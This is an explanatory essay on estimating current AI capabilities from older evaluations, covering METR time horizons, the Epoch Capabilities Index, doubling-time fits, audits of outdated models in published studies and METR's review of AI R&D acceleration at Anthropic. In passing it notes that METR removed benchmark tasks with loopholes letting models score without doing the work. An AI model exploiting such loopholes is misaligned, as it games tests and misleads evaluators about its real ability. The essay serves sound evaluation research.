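# Estimating what current AI models can do from older evaluations

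## How an old test result becomes an estimate for today

To evaluate an AI model, researchers give it a set of tasks, count how many it solves and publish the result, often many months later. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so better ones are usually in use by the time anyone reads the study. One remedy is to estimate a current model's score from the old score and an assumed rate of capability growth since then. The old score is the anchor result, and the estimated score is a carried-forward estimate.

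Suppose a reader in December 2026 wants to know what the best current models can do. The reader has a study of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In that study, GPT-5 succeeded about half the time at software tasks that would take a skilled person two hours.

The reader could treat the result as current, which assumes that models' capabilities haven't grown in sixteen months. Hardly anyone would defend that assumption, but people make it without noticing whenever they cite a test of one model as a finding about "AI". *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes an invented but plausible case in which a clinician reads in an abstract that language models fail at diagnosis, but the abstract doesn't mention that the researchers tested one small model with no tools and no reasoning mode.

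Discarding a study as out of date is too strict, because an old result still carries some information about the present. Newer models seldom lose an ability outright, so a success from 2025 probably still holds and sets a rough minimum for what current models can do. It is less clear whether old failures still hold. A reader who ignores everything older than a few months may also be left with little besides developers' announcements about their own products.

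The remaining option is to adjust the old result. This assumes the most, because capabilities must have grown by a rule and the reader must know it. The adjusted result is also only a conjecture about a test that nobody has run. Gringras and Salahshoor caution, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." Some failures from 2025 would turn up again if someone repeated the test on the newest model.

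### The calculation

A quantity that grows exponentially has a doubling time, the time in which it becomes twice as large. Given one, the adjustment takes a single line:

present value = anchor value × 2^(age / doubling time)

The age of the evidence is the time from the tested model's release to the date the estimate is for, regardless of when the study was published. The evidence in a paper on GPT-5 published last month is therefore sixteen months old.

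If task length doubles every four months, it doubles four times in the sixteen months from August 2025 to December 2026, so two hours grows to an estimated 32 hours (2 × 2^4). With a doubling time of eight months, the estimate would be 8 hours.

On a logarithmic scale the same growth is a straight line, because each doubling adds an equal step. Some capability indices already have this property and gain roughly the same number of points every year. For those the reader adds instead of multiplying:

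present value = anchor value + points per year × age in years

An index that stood at 150 for GPT-5 and gains 15 points a year would stand at 170 after sixteen months.

Neither version works on a plain percentage score, which cannot pass 100. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, explains that a very good model and an extremely good one both score 100%, while a bad model and a terrible one both score zero. By its account, benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models solve nearly all the tasks and their scores no longer distinguish them. An estimate that spans sixteen months therefore needs a measure with a wider range.

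### Two measures with more room

The better known one is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length is measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sets out the method. The researchers first timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average, as they attempted the tasks. Each task's length was the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. The researchers used more than 800 timed attempts and estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human time. Task lengths ranged from one second to 30 hours.

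Models then tried the same tasks, about eight times each, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail. For each model the researchers fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. Without its logarithms, the equation is:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Only the ratio of t to h matters, because the curve is fitted to the logarithm of task length. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 1 should succeed at two thirds of its attempts on one-hour tasks, half on two-hour tasks and a fifth on eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80%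 horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so a reader who cares about dependable work should start from a much shorter horizon.

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, addresses some of the ways people misread the number. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works; on tasks it completes, the model is typically several times faster. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, close to the anchor in the example. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

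The two hours are also the time a newcomer to the work would need. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Nearly all the tasks are also software work that a computer can mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents METR's newest results, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept up their exponential pace on some capabilities but remained weaker on work that calls for judgment. It reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. The 32-hour estimate in the example therefore applies to software work that a computer can check, not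 to research or management.

The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. The calculation uses only benchmark scores, with no assumption about how capability relates to release date, developer or computing power. A model qualifies if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, the range in which a test can still distinguish between models. The statistical method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places models and benchmarks on one scale, much as a chess rating can cover both players and puzzles. It links easy tests to hard ones through models that took several of the same tests.

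Each model gets one number, its ECI value, with a 90% interval. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The points have no natural unit, so a reader has to translate an ECI value into expected scores on particular benchmarks, which rise at very different rates as ECI increases. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, the same rise takes about 35 points. At 15 points a year, the ARC-AGI rise takes about ten months and the WeirdML rise more than two years.

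### What has to hold

The estimate of 32 hours depends on six premises:

1. The anchor is right: GPT-5's horizon really was about two hours.
2. The scale is one on which growth is regular, so that going from 16 to 32 hours takes about as long as going from 2 to 4.
3. The reader knows the growth rate.
4. The rate held over the whole gap.
5. The current model lies on the trend.
6. Elicitation is comparable, meaning the prompts, tools, software and computing budget with which testers run a model.

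The anchor is less certain than a figure like "2 hours 17 minutes" suggests. METR (2026) repeated its measurements in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks. GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% even though the model had not changed, and those of two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. With GPT-5's new figure of 3.5 hours as the anchor, the estimate for December becomes 56 hours.

In March, METR (2026) described the sources of error in a note on its modelling assumptions. The choice of tasks matters most, often changing the estimate by a factor of two in either direction. Human times are also noisy, with about 80% of single timed attempts falling within a factor of three of a task's true length. Errors also grow as a model's horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours on all 228 tasks and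 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the 34 that are publicly available. METR did not suspect cheating. Much of the result depended on a few long tasks on which the model happened to do well. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for the same model as 5 to 66 hours. Since May, METR's page has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. An estimate of 32 hours is well above that limit, so the older tasks could not have confirmed or refuted it.

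The growth rate is more reliable than the anchor. Kwa and colleagues explain that if the tasks happen to be easy for machines, every model's horizon comes out too high together, so the slope of the trend hardly changes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous re-analysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), also supports this. Doubling times shifted by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between people, changed individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. Any error in the anchor still carries over in full to the estimate for today.

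Regular growth is harder to defend, because a tenfold increase may not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-fitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty for a machine rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In that fit, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An anchor between 2 and 30 minutes is therefore a poor starting point, but a two-hour anchor is outside that range. Gregory Lewis objects more broadly in *General capability* (2026) that no AI measure has properly equal intervals. He compares the ECI to IQ, where the size of a step depends on modelling assumptions. If he is right, scores can still rank models, but "15 points a year" is partly a product of the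 method. This matters less to a reader who only wants a score on the same scale than to one who wants to know how much more able the new model is.

A rate that was correct for the past can be wrong for the period between the old test and today. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), gives a central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The GPT-5 example covers time before and after that change. If a doubling time of eight months had shrunk to four after the first two months, the estimate would be 27 hours instead of 8. One company's record doesn't establish the rate for all companies. Backtests show how often such changes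 make estimates wrong, by giving a method only the data up to a past date and comparing its estimates with later results. Published forecasts can be checked in the same way once the results are known.

The trend describes the best models, so both the model that was tested and the model being estimated have to be among the best. Suppose the study had tested GPT-5 mini, a cheaper model that OpenAI released on the same day as GPT-5. At its medium setting, GPT-5 mini has an ECI of about 142 in Epoch AI's data. That is eight points below GPT-5, or roughly half a year of growth at 15 points a year. A reader who mistook it for one of the best models of August 2025 would get an estimate for December 2026 that is about half a year behind. A new model may also be above or below the trend, and the quickest way to find out is to check its scores on other benchmarks.

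Elicitation, meaning how testers set up and prompt a model, can matter more than all of this. Before METR runs a model on its main tasks, its staff choose the software that gives the model tools, try it on a small practice set and fix spurious failures. Afterwards they check whether the limit on how much text the model could use was high enough. Many academic studies instead paste a question into a chat window. Gringras and Salahshoor cite earlier work by METR in which the set-up affected results on certain tasks far more than the model version did. If a 2025 study used a bare prompt and today's user runs the model with tools, the formula's estimate will be too low, because no growth rate accounts for the gain from the change in set-up.

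### The present, the future and the models nobody outside has seen

The same arithmetic can be used for forecasts. Kwa and colleagues used it to project when models would reach a horizon of one working month, which they expected between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That forecast has to assume that the rate will hold. Estimating the present is easier because people can test current models, and some of their scores are probably already out, so a reader can check whether the rate held before relying on the estimate.

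"The best models", though, can mean frontier models, which are the most capable in existence at a given date, or the public frontier, which includes only released models. Most evidence concerns the public frontier. Gringras and Salahshoor measure each study against the publicly available model with the highest ECI at the time of testing. METR's results page also covers public models, but it has gaps. After its May update, it still listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without a horizon.

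The internal frontier also includes models that a developer has built but not released. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic gave METR staff rare access to internal data on such models. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the data covered three models better than any the public had seen. Anthropic had earlier reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR estimated 1.9 on the company's own index and, as Infobae reports, attributed the difference to the unreleased models. The interval around METR's estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference is well within the margin of error. Outsiders can do little to reduce this uncertainty, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

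A trend fitted to public release dates estimates what the best publicly available models can do. To estimate what the best internal models can do, a reader would have to add the time a developer has a model before releasing it to the age of the evidence. If the doubling time is four months and the developer has the model for four months before release, the estimate rises from 32 hours to 64.

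## How old the published evidence is

The GPT-5 example started from one of the best models of its day, but most published studies test models that were already behind the best. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this gap in the largest of four recent audits of the research literature. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 with keywords about language models, and found 112,303. Of these, 18,574 reported a numerical result for at least one named model on an applied task, in fields such as medicine, law, coding, education and science. A language model sorted the papers, and the two researchers checked its work against a sample they had coded by hand.

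Across the 12,668 papers where it could be calculated, the median gap in ECI value between the most capable model tested and the best model publicly available on the day of the test was 10.45 points. That is a little more than the eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. In about one paper in six, researchers had used the best model available. In 983 papers from 2025 and 2026, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or something older, and the median gap was 29 points.

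The gap also widened by about 4 points a year. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, on Epoch AI's trend, so the models in papers improved at about two thirds of that pace.

### Guessing the date and the model

The calculation requires the date of each test, because that determines which model was the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor found a date in only 18% of the 4,757 papers whose full text they could search. For all the others, they assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the day the model came out if that was later.

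The headline figure depends heavily on the assumed test date, because an earlier date means comparing the tested model with a weaker frontier. Among the 746 papers with a stated test date and a model with an ECI value, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure.

The mix of papers may explain part of the difference. The full texts that Gringras and Salahshoor could retrieve came disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, and the median gap was only 2.21 points for 2024 papers, against 14.01 for later ones. The typical delay may also be longer than 180 days. With an assumed delay of a year, the median gap for all papers drops to 3.83 points. That figure is probably too low, because a year's delay would put the test before the model's release for 5,359 papers. The rule moves those tests to release day, when the model was closest to the frontier. The gap stayed positive under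 every delay Gringras and Salahshoor tried, but its size is uncertain by a factor of three or more.

Converting the gap into months requires a second assumption about the rate of progress. The 10.45-point gap is about nine months of progress at 14 ECI points a year, or about 21 months at 6 points a year. Both rates come from trends fitted to model release dates.

| Date of the test | Median gap (ECI points) | Months at 14 points a year | Months at 6 points a year |
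|---|---|---|---|
| Day of publication | 14.84 | 13 | 30 |
| 90 days before | 12.63 | 11 | 25 |
| 180 days before | 10.45 | 9 | 21 |
| 270 days before | 7.74 | 7 | 15 |
| 365 days before | 3.83 | 3 | 8 |
| Stated by the authors (746 papers) | 3.52 | 3 | 7 |

At the rate of 12.5 points a year that Gringras and Salahshoor cite, the gap would equal ten months of progress. That is the best rate to use here because it covers the years in which the gap arose.

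A reader who works in ECI points can skip this conversion, because today's frontier is the tested model's value plus the gap at the time of the test plus growth since then, and only the last term requires a rate. The conversion matters for a measure such as the time horizon, where the formula uses an age in months. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of almost 5 in nine months and 38 in 21 months. The factor of 38 is probably nonsense, because it combines slow growth on one scale with fast growth on the other.

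Gringras and Salahshoor sometimes had to guess the model as well. In 1,897 of the papers, the abstract named only "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many models. They counted all of these as GPT-3.5. The overall median fell from 10.45 points to 2.21 when they instead assumed the best model that ChatGPT offered at the time, and to 7.49 when they dropped these papers. They also found the model named in the full text of 189 of these papers. The GPT-3.5 assumption had made the gap too large in 119 of them and too small in none, so the true median is more likely to be below 10.45 than above it.

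### Older models, weaker models and missing settings

The shortfall has several parts that need different corrections. Gringras and Salahshoor define temporal lag as the time between the release of the tested model and the release of the best model available when the test was run. Tier lag arises when researchers test a weaker model even though the developer already offers a stronger one of about the same age, such as GPT-5 mini instead of GPT-5. Counting the months since a model's release corrects only for temporal lag.

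The size of tier lag is hard to estimate. In 4,014 papers, the tested model had a stronger sibling released within 90 days, and the median difference was 12.63 points. The difference had to be positive because a paper counted only if a stronger sibling existed. In 2,588 of these papers, the pair was GPT-4 and a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, whose recorded release dates are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4's release one day earlier, and with that date the pair no longer qualifies and the median falls to 8.54.

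The remaining part is configuration, their term for the details of elicitation, and they could measure only what authors had reported about it. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. Of 1,044 abstracts about such models, 2.2% mentioned whether the mode was on, compared with 21.2% of full texts. For models that can use tools, 5.6% of full texts mentioned tool use. Only 36 of 3,052 full texts gave every setting that applied.

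To illustrate how much such settings might affect results, Gringras and Salahshoor took a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and reduced it step by step to 9.9% by removing reasoning, tools and other help. The example is weak evidence because they had direct measurements for only three of the nine steps, and each of those also involved a switch to an older model. It still shows why an unreported setting matters when someone uses an old score to estimate what current models can do, because the reader can't tell how much of a low score came from the model and how much from the way researchers ran it.

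### Why medical trials test older models

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the lag in time rather than in capability. They collected 11,628 records dated January 2023 to June 2026 from PubMed, the main index of medical research. For the 5,775 that named a model with a known release date, they counted the quarters between the newest named model's release and the study's publication. The average rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the spring of 2026.

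Some increase in average age was unavoidable, because a model that gets no further releases ages by a quarter every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that if researchers had kept using their 2023 mix of models, the average age would have reached almost 11 quarters. Moving to newer models offset 56% of that increase.

Randomised trials, usually the strongest evidence, had the longest lag. The median trial tested a model released seven quarters before publication, compared with one quarter for the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review). After adjustment for publication date, trials used models 4.62 quarters older than those in the reference group of other empirical studies, and preprints used models 1.13 quarters newer. The estimate for trials is less certain because it covers only 58 trials, and in a second analysis based on averages the difference was 1.57 quarters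 and no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag in trials to the choice of model rather than to the years that trials take. They found that 62% of trials tested a model family whose developer had stopped releasing new versions, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials lagged no further behind than other study designs, although that group included only 22 trials.

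Their method can't reliably separate the two explanations. They classed a family as discontinued if its last release came before 2024. A team that started a trial with the current ChatGPT in mid-2023 and published two years later would count as having chosen a discontinued model, even though the real cause was the length of the trial. For families still in development, they assumed that each study had used the newest version available at publication. This assumption hides most of the delay in a slow trial, so it is not surprising that the difference between designs disappeared.

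Journals lag behind preprints in other audits too. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 publications from July 2025 to July 2026. The newest model in each was a median of 281 days old at publication. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. In 35 of the 40, at least one tested model already had a successor in the same family. Iacono chose the publications for variety and was the only human coder, with help from a language model, so the figures describe only those 40. Recent preprints can also test old models. In three that appeared on 15 July 2026, the newest models were 455 to 722 days old.

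Readers who rely on randomised trials will therefore usually have to extrapolate over a longer period. Often they can't identify the starting point, because half the trials in the PubMed study had no model version, access date or similar detail in the title or abstract.

### When nobody can run the old model

An old result is easier to correct while the model is still available, as GPT-5 was when METR measured its time horizon a second time. Once a developer withdraws a commercial model, outsiders can't repeat the test.

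Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, looked up the retirement dates of the 50 models that biomedical abstracts named most often. They found 8,931 mentions of these models in 5,242 papers. In 41.6% of the mentions, the developer had retired the model by the time the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. Only 2.9% of the mentions were of models already retired at publication. The median time from publication to retirement was 538 days.

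Some cases are more abrupt than average. A third of the 172 papers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic withdrew it in October 2025. According to the schedule Wolfrath and colleagues consulted in July 2026, OpenAI would retire GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, two of the three most-mentioned models, on 23 October 2026, and GPT-5 on 11 December. The reader in the earlier example, who wants to carry a GPT-5 result forward to December 2026, would have only days left to check it on GPT-5.

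The retirement schedule also affects the ECI, because Epoch AI uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 to fix the index's scale. Once both models are retired, nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can run them on a new benchmark. Epoch AI can then place the benchmark on the scale only by using results from other models.

Retirement is mostly a problem with commercial models, which made up 78% of the mentions. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and keep a copy. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend such models for work that others will need to repeat years later. That advice has a drawback for estimates of the frontier, because the best open-weight models usually trail the best commercial ones, so the results would already be behind the frontier when the tests were run.

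### Which conclusions go out of date

None of these audits shows which findings are wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any studies, but they tested whether papers with negative conclusions used models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. They found no clear difference, so pessimistic findings in this literature don't seem to result mainly from weaker models.

General claims based on a result do go out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw their conclusion about "AI" or language models as a class instead of the model tested, and that the odds of this rose by about 23% a year. In Iacono's example, it remains true that GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024, but "Large language models achieve 68%" is a claim about whatever models exist when someone reads it.

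Iacono sorts claims by how quickly they are likely to become outdated. Claims about accuracy, rankings and what AI can't do are most at risk, since one new release can overturn them. OpenAI reported 33.2% for GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified and 74.9% for GPT-5, though it had also changed the test conditions. A product's refusals, speed and cost can change even without a new model.

Findings about mechanisms may stay accurate longer than scores. If researchers show that a model's answers depend on the wording of the question, a later model may score higher and still have the same weakness. Researchers would need to retest for the weakness, because they can't predict it from how fast scores have risen.

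Findings about effects on people and institutions often age even more slowly. A trial might find that doctors overrule correct advice from a model. If the cause is how doctors treat advice, a more accurate model won't remove it. But if they overruled the model because it was so often wrong, the finding applies only to that model and its period. Either way, it remains true as a record of what happened. Iacono proposes these categories but has not tested how fast each kind of claim ages.

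An older result can be carried forward by multiplying it by a rate of capability growth only if it measures what a model can do and its scale leaves room for higher scores. The calculation makes no sense for a finding about trust or working habits.

### What authors could report

Readers would have to guess much less if authors reported a few more details. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, and want journals to reject without review any paper that lacks one of three details: the exact model version, whether the claim concerns the frontier or a particular tier, and whether reasoning mode was on. They estimate that reporting these takes about two sentences.

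A later reader who knows the exact version can look up the model's release date and ECI value, then calculate the age of the evidence and the model's distance from the frontier. The reasoning mode shows whether the set-up resembles the one people use now. The test date is on the full checklist but not among the three, which is odd given how much missing dates affect the audit's own headline result. A separate specification for the same checklist makes the date compulsory, and the two versions have yet to be reconciled. The date matters most for products like ChatGPT, where it may be the only clue to which model answered.

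Reporting rules alone may change little. CONSORT-AI, a reporting guideline for clinical trials of AI, already calls for the version of the algorithm, but Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that half the trials they checked did not give it in the abstract. They want journals to enforce the rule when authors submit papers, and they suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model partway through.

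Iacono's proposals go further because they would produce new data. When a journal accepts a paper, the authors would add a note on the models released since the test and the conclusions those models might affect. For claims that are both important and likely to change, they would choose a small set of cases in advance, rerun them on a newer model, and publish the result next to the original. Only three of Iacono's 40 publications included a clear rerun of this kind.

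Unlike an audit, a rerun would give later readers a growth rate measured on the study's own task. They would no longer have to borrow one from software tasks or general benchmarks. The estimate would be rough. If each model answers 50 questions and gets about half of them right, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points, or somewhat less if both answer the same questions. Nobody has yet tested whether such small reruns predict the results of a full rerun. If the authors run both models with the same tools and prompts before the developer retires the older one, they could also separate progress in the models from better elicitation.

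## Growth rates fitted to model release dates

Analysts usually estimate a growth rate by fitting a line to past results, plotted by model release date. METR alone has published doubling times for the time horizon ranging from 89 to 207 days. These estimates cover largely the same models, and most of the spread comes from choices an analyst makes before fitting the line.

### From scores to a slope

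The analyst first decides which models to include. METR fits its trend to models that set a record when they came out. A line through every release would also include small, cheap models, and its slope would then depend partly on how many such models developers happened to release. However, record scores run slightly high on average, because every measurement contains some luck and a model with a lucky score is more likely to set a record.

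The next step is to take the logarithm of the measure, which turns steady doubling into a straight line. A least-squares fit then finds the line with the smallest total squared distance from the points:

log₂(horizon) = a + b × release date

With dates in days, b is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b days. The ECI needs no logarithm, so its slope is in points per year.

A doubling time can be calculated from just two models. In METR's January 2026 figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 273 days later, had one of 320 minutes. That 5.3-fold increase is 2.4 doublings, or one about every 113 days. Replacing Claude Opus 4.5 with GPT-5, which was released 164 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had a horizon of 214 minutes, gives a doubling time of 89 days. With only two points, an error in either one directly changes the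 slope, so analysts prefer to fit many models.

Finally, METR calculates an interval for the doubling time by bootstrapping. A program draws a random sample from the existing task families, tasks and attempts, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates every model's horizon from that sample and refits the line. After many rounds, the spread of the slopes gives the interval. For models released since 2023, METR's doubling time is 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days.

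That interval accounts for luck in the choice of tasks and in the attempts, but not for the starting date, which stays the same in every round.

### The starting date

Kwa and colleagues gave a doubling time of 207 days in their 2025 paper. METR's January 2026 table has three more doubling times, one for each starting year. The last column shows growth per year, calculated from the older figure in the first row and the newer figures in the other rows.

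| Period of the fit | First set of tasks | Version 1.1 | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019, in the 2025 paper | 207 days | | 3.4 times |
| From 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 7 times |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The 89-day figure lies outside the interval for the fit from 2023, so moving the start by one year changed the estimate by more than the bootstrap interval covered. METR printed no interval for the fits from 2024, where one would be most useful because those fits use the fewest models. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that METR's original paper had already suggested a doubling every three to five months since 2024. That suggestion was based on six data points.

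The doubling time gets shorter with each later starting year. If growth had been perfectly exponential, the starting year would hardly change it, so either growth has sped up or the newest measurements are too high relative to the old ones.

A long window gives a steadier slope, but it includes a period when developers trained models differently. The pace between GPT-2 and GPT-3 has little bearing on what happened after August 2025. A short window is closer to the period that matters, but a single odd result can skew the slope. The choice of window matters more when extrapolating over a longer gap. For the GPT-5 example, 131 days is the most defensible of the three, and 89 is a reasonable fast variant.

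The choice of end date can distort a fitted growth rate, just as the choice of start date can. Lee observes that Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which was only two months older. Anyone who fitted a line then would have seen a sharp upturn. But Opus 4.6's horizon has an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Measured from GPT-5 alone, the lower limit implies a doubling time of about a year and the upper limit one of six weeks. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration might have been a statistical artifact, and this evidence could not rule that out.

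### How new tasks changed the trend

METR's doubling times also fell in January 2026 without any new model. METR had expanded its task set from 170 to 228, adding 73 tasks, dropping 15 and revising 53. Most of the tasks it dropped or revised had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model score points without doing the work. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

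On the new tasks, the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell and those of recent models rose, so the line fitted from 2023 became steeper. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, for example, the doubling time is 126 days on the old tasks and 89 days on the new ones, although the models and their release dates are the same.

METR switched to different testing software at the same time, so either change could have been responsible. To separate their effects, it ran some models with both the old and new software. For o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, the tasks mattered much more than the software. Its horizon on the new tasks was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. With the new software, its horizon was 78 minutes on the old tasks and 119 on the new ones.

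The doubling time fitted from 2019 onward stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. METR re-estimated 14 of 33 models. Some of the rest were no longer available, and others would have needed a lot of work on the software that gives them tools.

METR notes that the new rate since 2023 lies within the old interval, but at 131 days it is close to the lower limit of 129. METR also explains that this is weak reassurance, because the interval describes how much the answer might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and these two sets overlap heavily. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and therefore have a slightly different trend. It considers the new set better overall.

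Errors in the lengths of the new set's long tasks could bias the slope. People had completed only 5 of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions, and METR estimated the length of the rest. An error shared by all tasks would not change the slope, but only recent models solve many long tasks. If METR overestimated the lengths of only the long tasks, recent models' horizons would be too long, older models' horizons would be about right, and growth would look faster than it was.

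In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR described the larger task set as nearly saturated and said that measuring stronger models would require longer tasks. It published an update with a new set on 20 November 2026. A secondary report puts the new doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That figure is unconfirmed, and it shouldn't be compared with any row of the table until its starting year is known. If it is correct, it falls between the rates from 2023 and from 2024. A change from 89 to 110 days would not by itself mean that progress had slowed, just as the earlier change from 109 to 89 didn't mean that it had sped up.

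### Reasoning models and the ECI

Epoch AI fits two lines to the ECI, one for reasoning models and one for non-reasoning models. The best reasoning models gained 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview. The line for non-reasoning models rises by 6 points a year.

The periods behind the rates of 6 and 14 points a year overlap, so these are not the rates before and after reasoning models. Five of the ten models used to fit the slower rate came out after o1-mini. Across the five earlier models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, scores rose by less than 4 points in fifteen months, or 3 points a year.

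The slower rate also depends heavily on GPT-4. Almost a year passed between GPT-4 and the next model on that line, Claude 3 Opus, and the score rose by only 0.3 points. Without GPT-4, the slope fitted to the other nine models is about 11 points a year instead of 6. GPT-4's score is also among the least certain of the ten, with an interval from 121 to 130. The rate for reasoning models is much more stable and stays at 14 points a year when o1-mini is left out.

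So the same table gives an earlier rate of 3, 6 or 11 points a year, and the speed-up is anywhere from 1.3 to almost 5 times. Most of this doesn't affect carrying a result forward from 2025, because the rate for that period is 14 points a year, but it makes it hard to judge whether progress is speeding up, since that depends on both rates.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looks for the date at which the trend in the best score bends. It finds that growth in the ECI accelerated by 90% in April 2024, before the first reasoning model came out, and that growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, from April 2026, compares four measures. Three of them accelerated, and two separate straight lines fitted those three best overall, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, an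 index based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Other curves fitted the individual measures about as well, and Epoch AI said it could not determine a precise rate.

Taken together, these fits make it likely that something sped up during 2024. They don't agree on how much.

### Published rates that new models overtook

Even a carefully fitted rate can become outdated within months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, tracks the length of the cyber-attack tasks that models can complete. It first estimated that this length doubles every 8 months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The first estimate, though recent and official, implied a growth rate about 40% lower than the revised one. New models then exceeded the revised trend as well.

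Anthropic's own account understated its pace for a different reason. It did not match what the company could see at the time. METR compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026 with a private version and other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

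### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR had this access through a study that lasted about eleven weeks and came out on 5 November 2026. The study's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The 1.9-fold speed-up (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) comes from comparing the index's growth before and after October 2025.

METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 times is wider because it also allows for doubts about whether the index measures the right thing. According to Infobae, METR cautions that the AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement.

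The estimate rose as newer models entered the data. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compares the speed-up of 1.7 times in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 and METR's 1.9 with the 1.5 or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier. He thinks the internal results rule out a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model with no other change of pace, though he says someone who looked only at public models could still argue for it.

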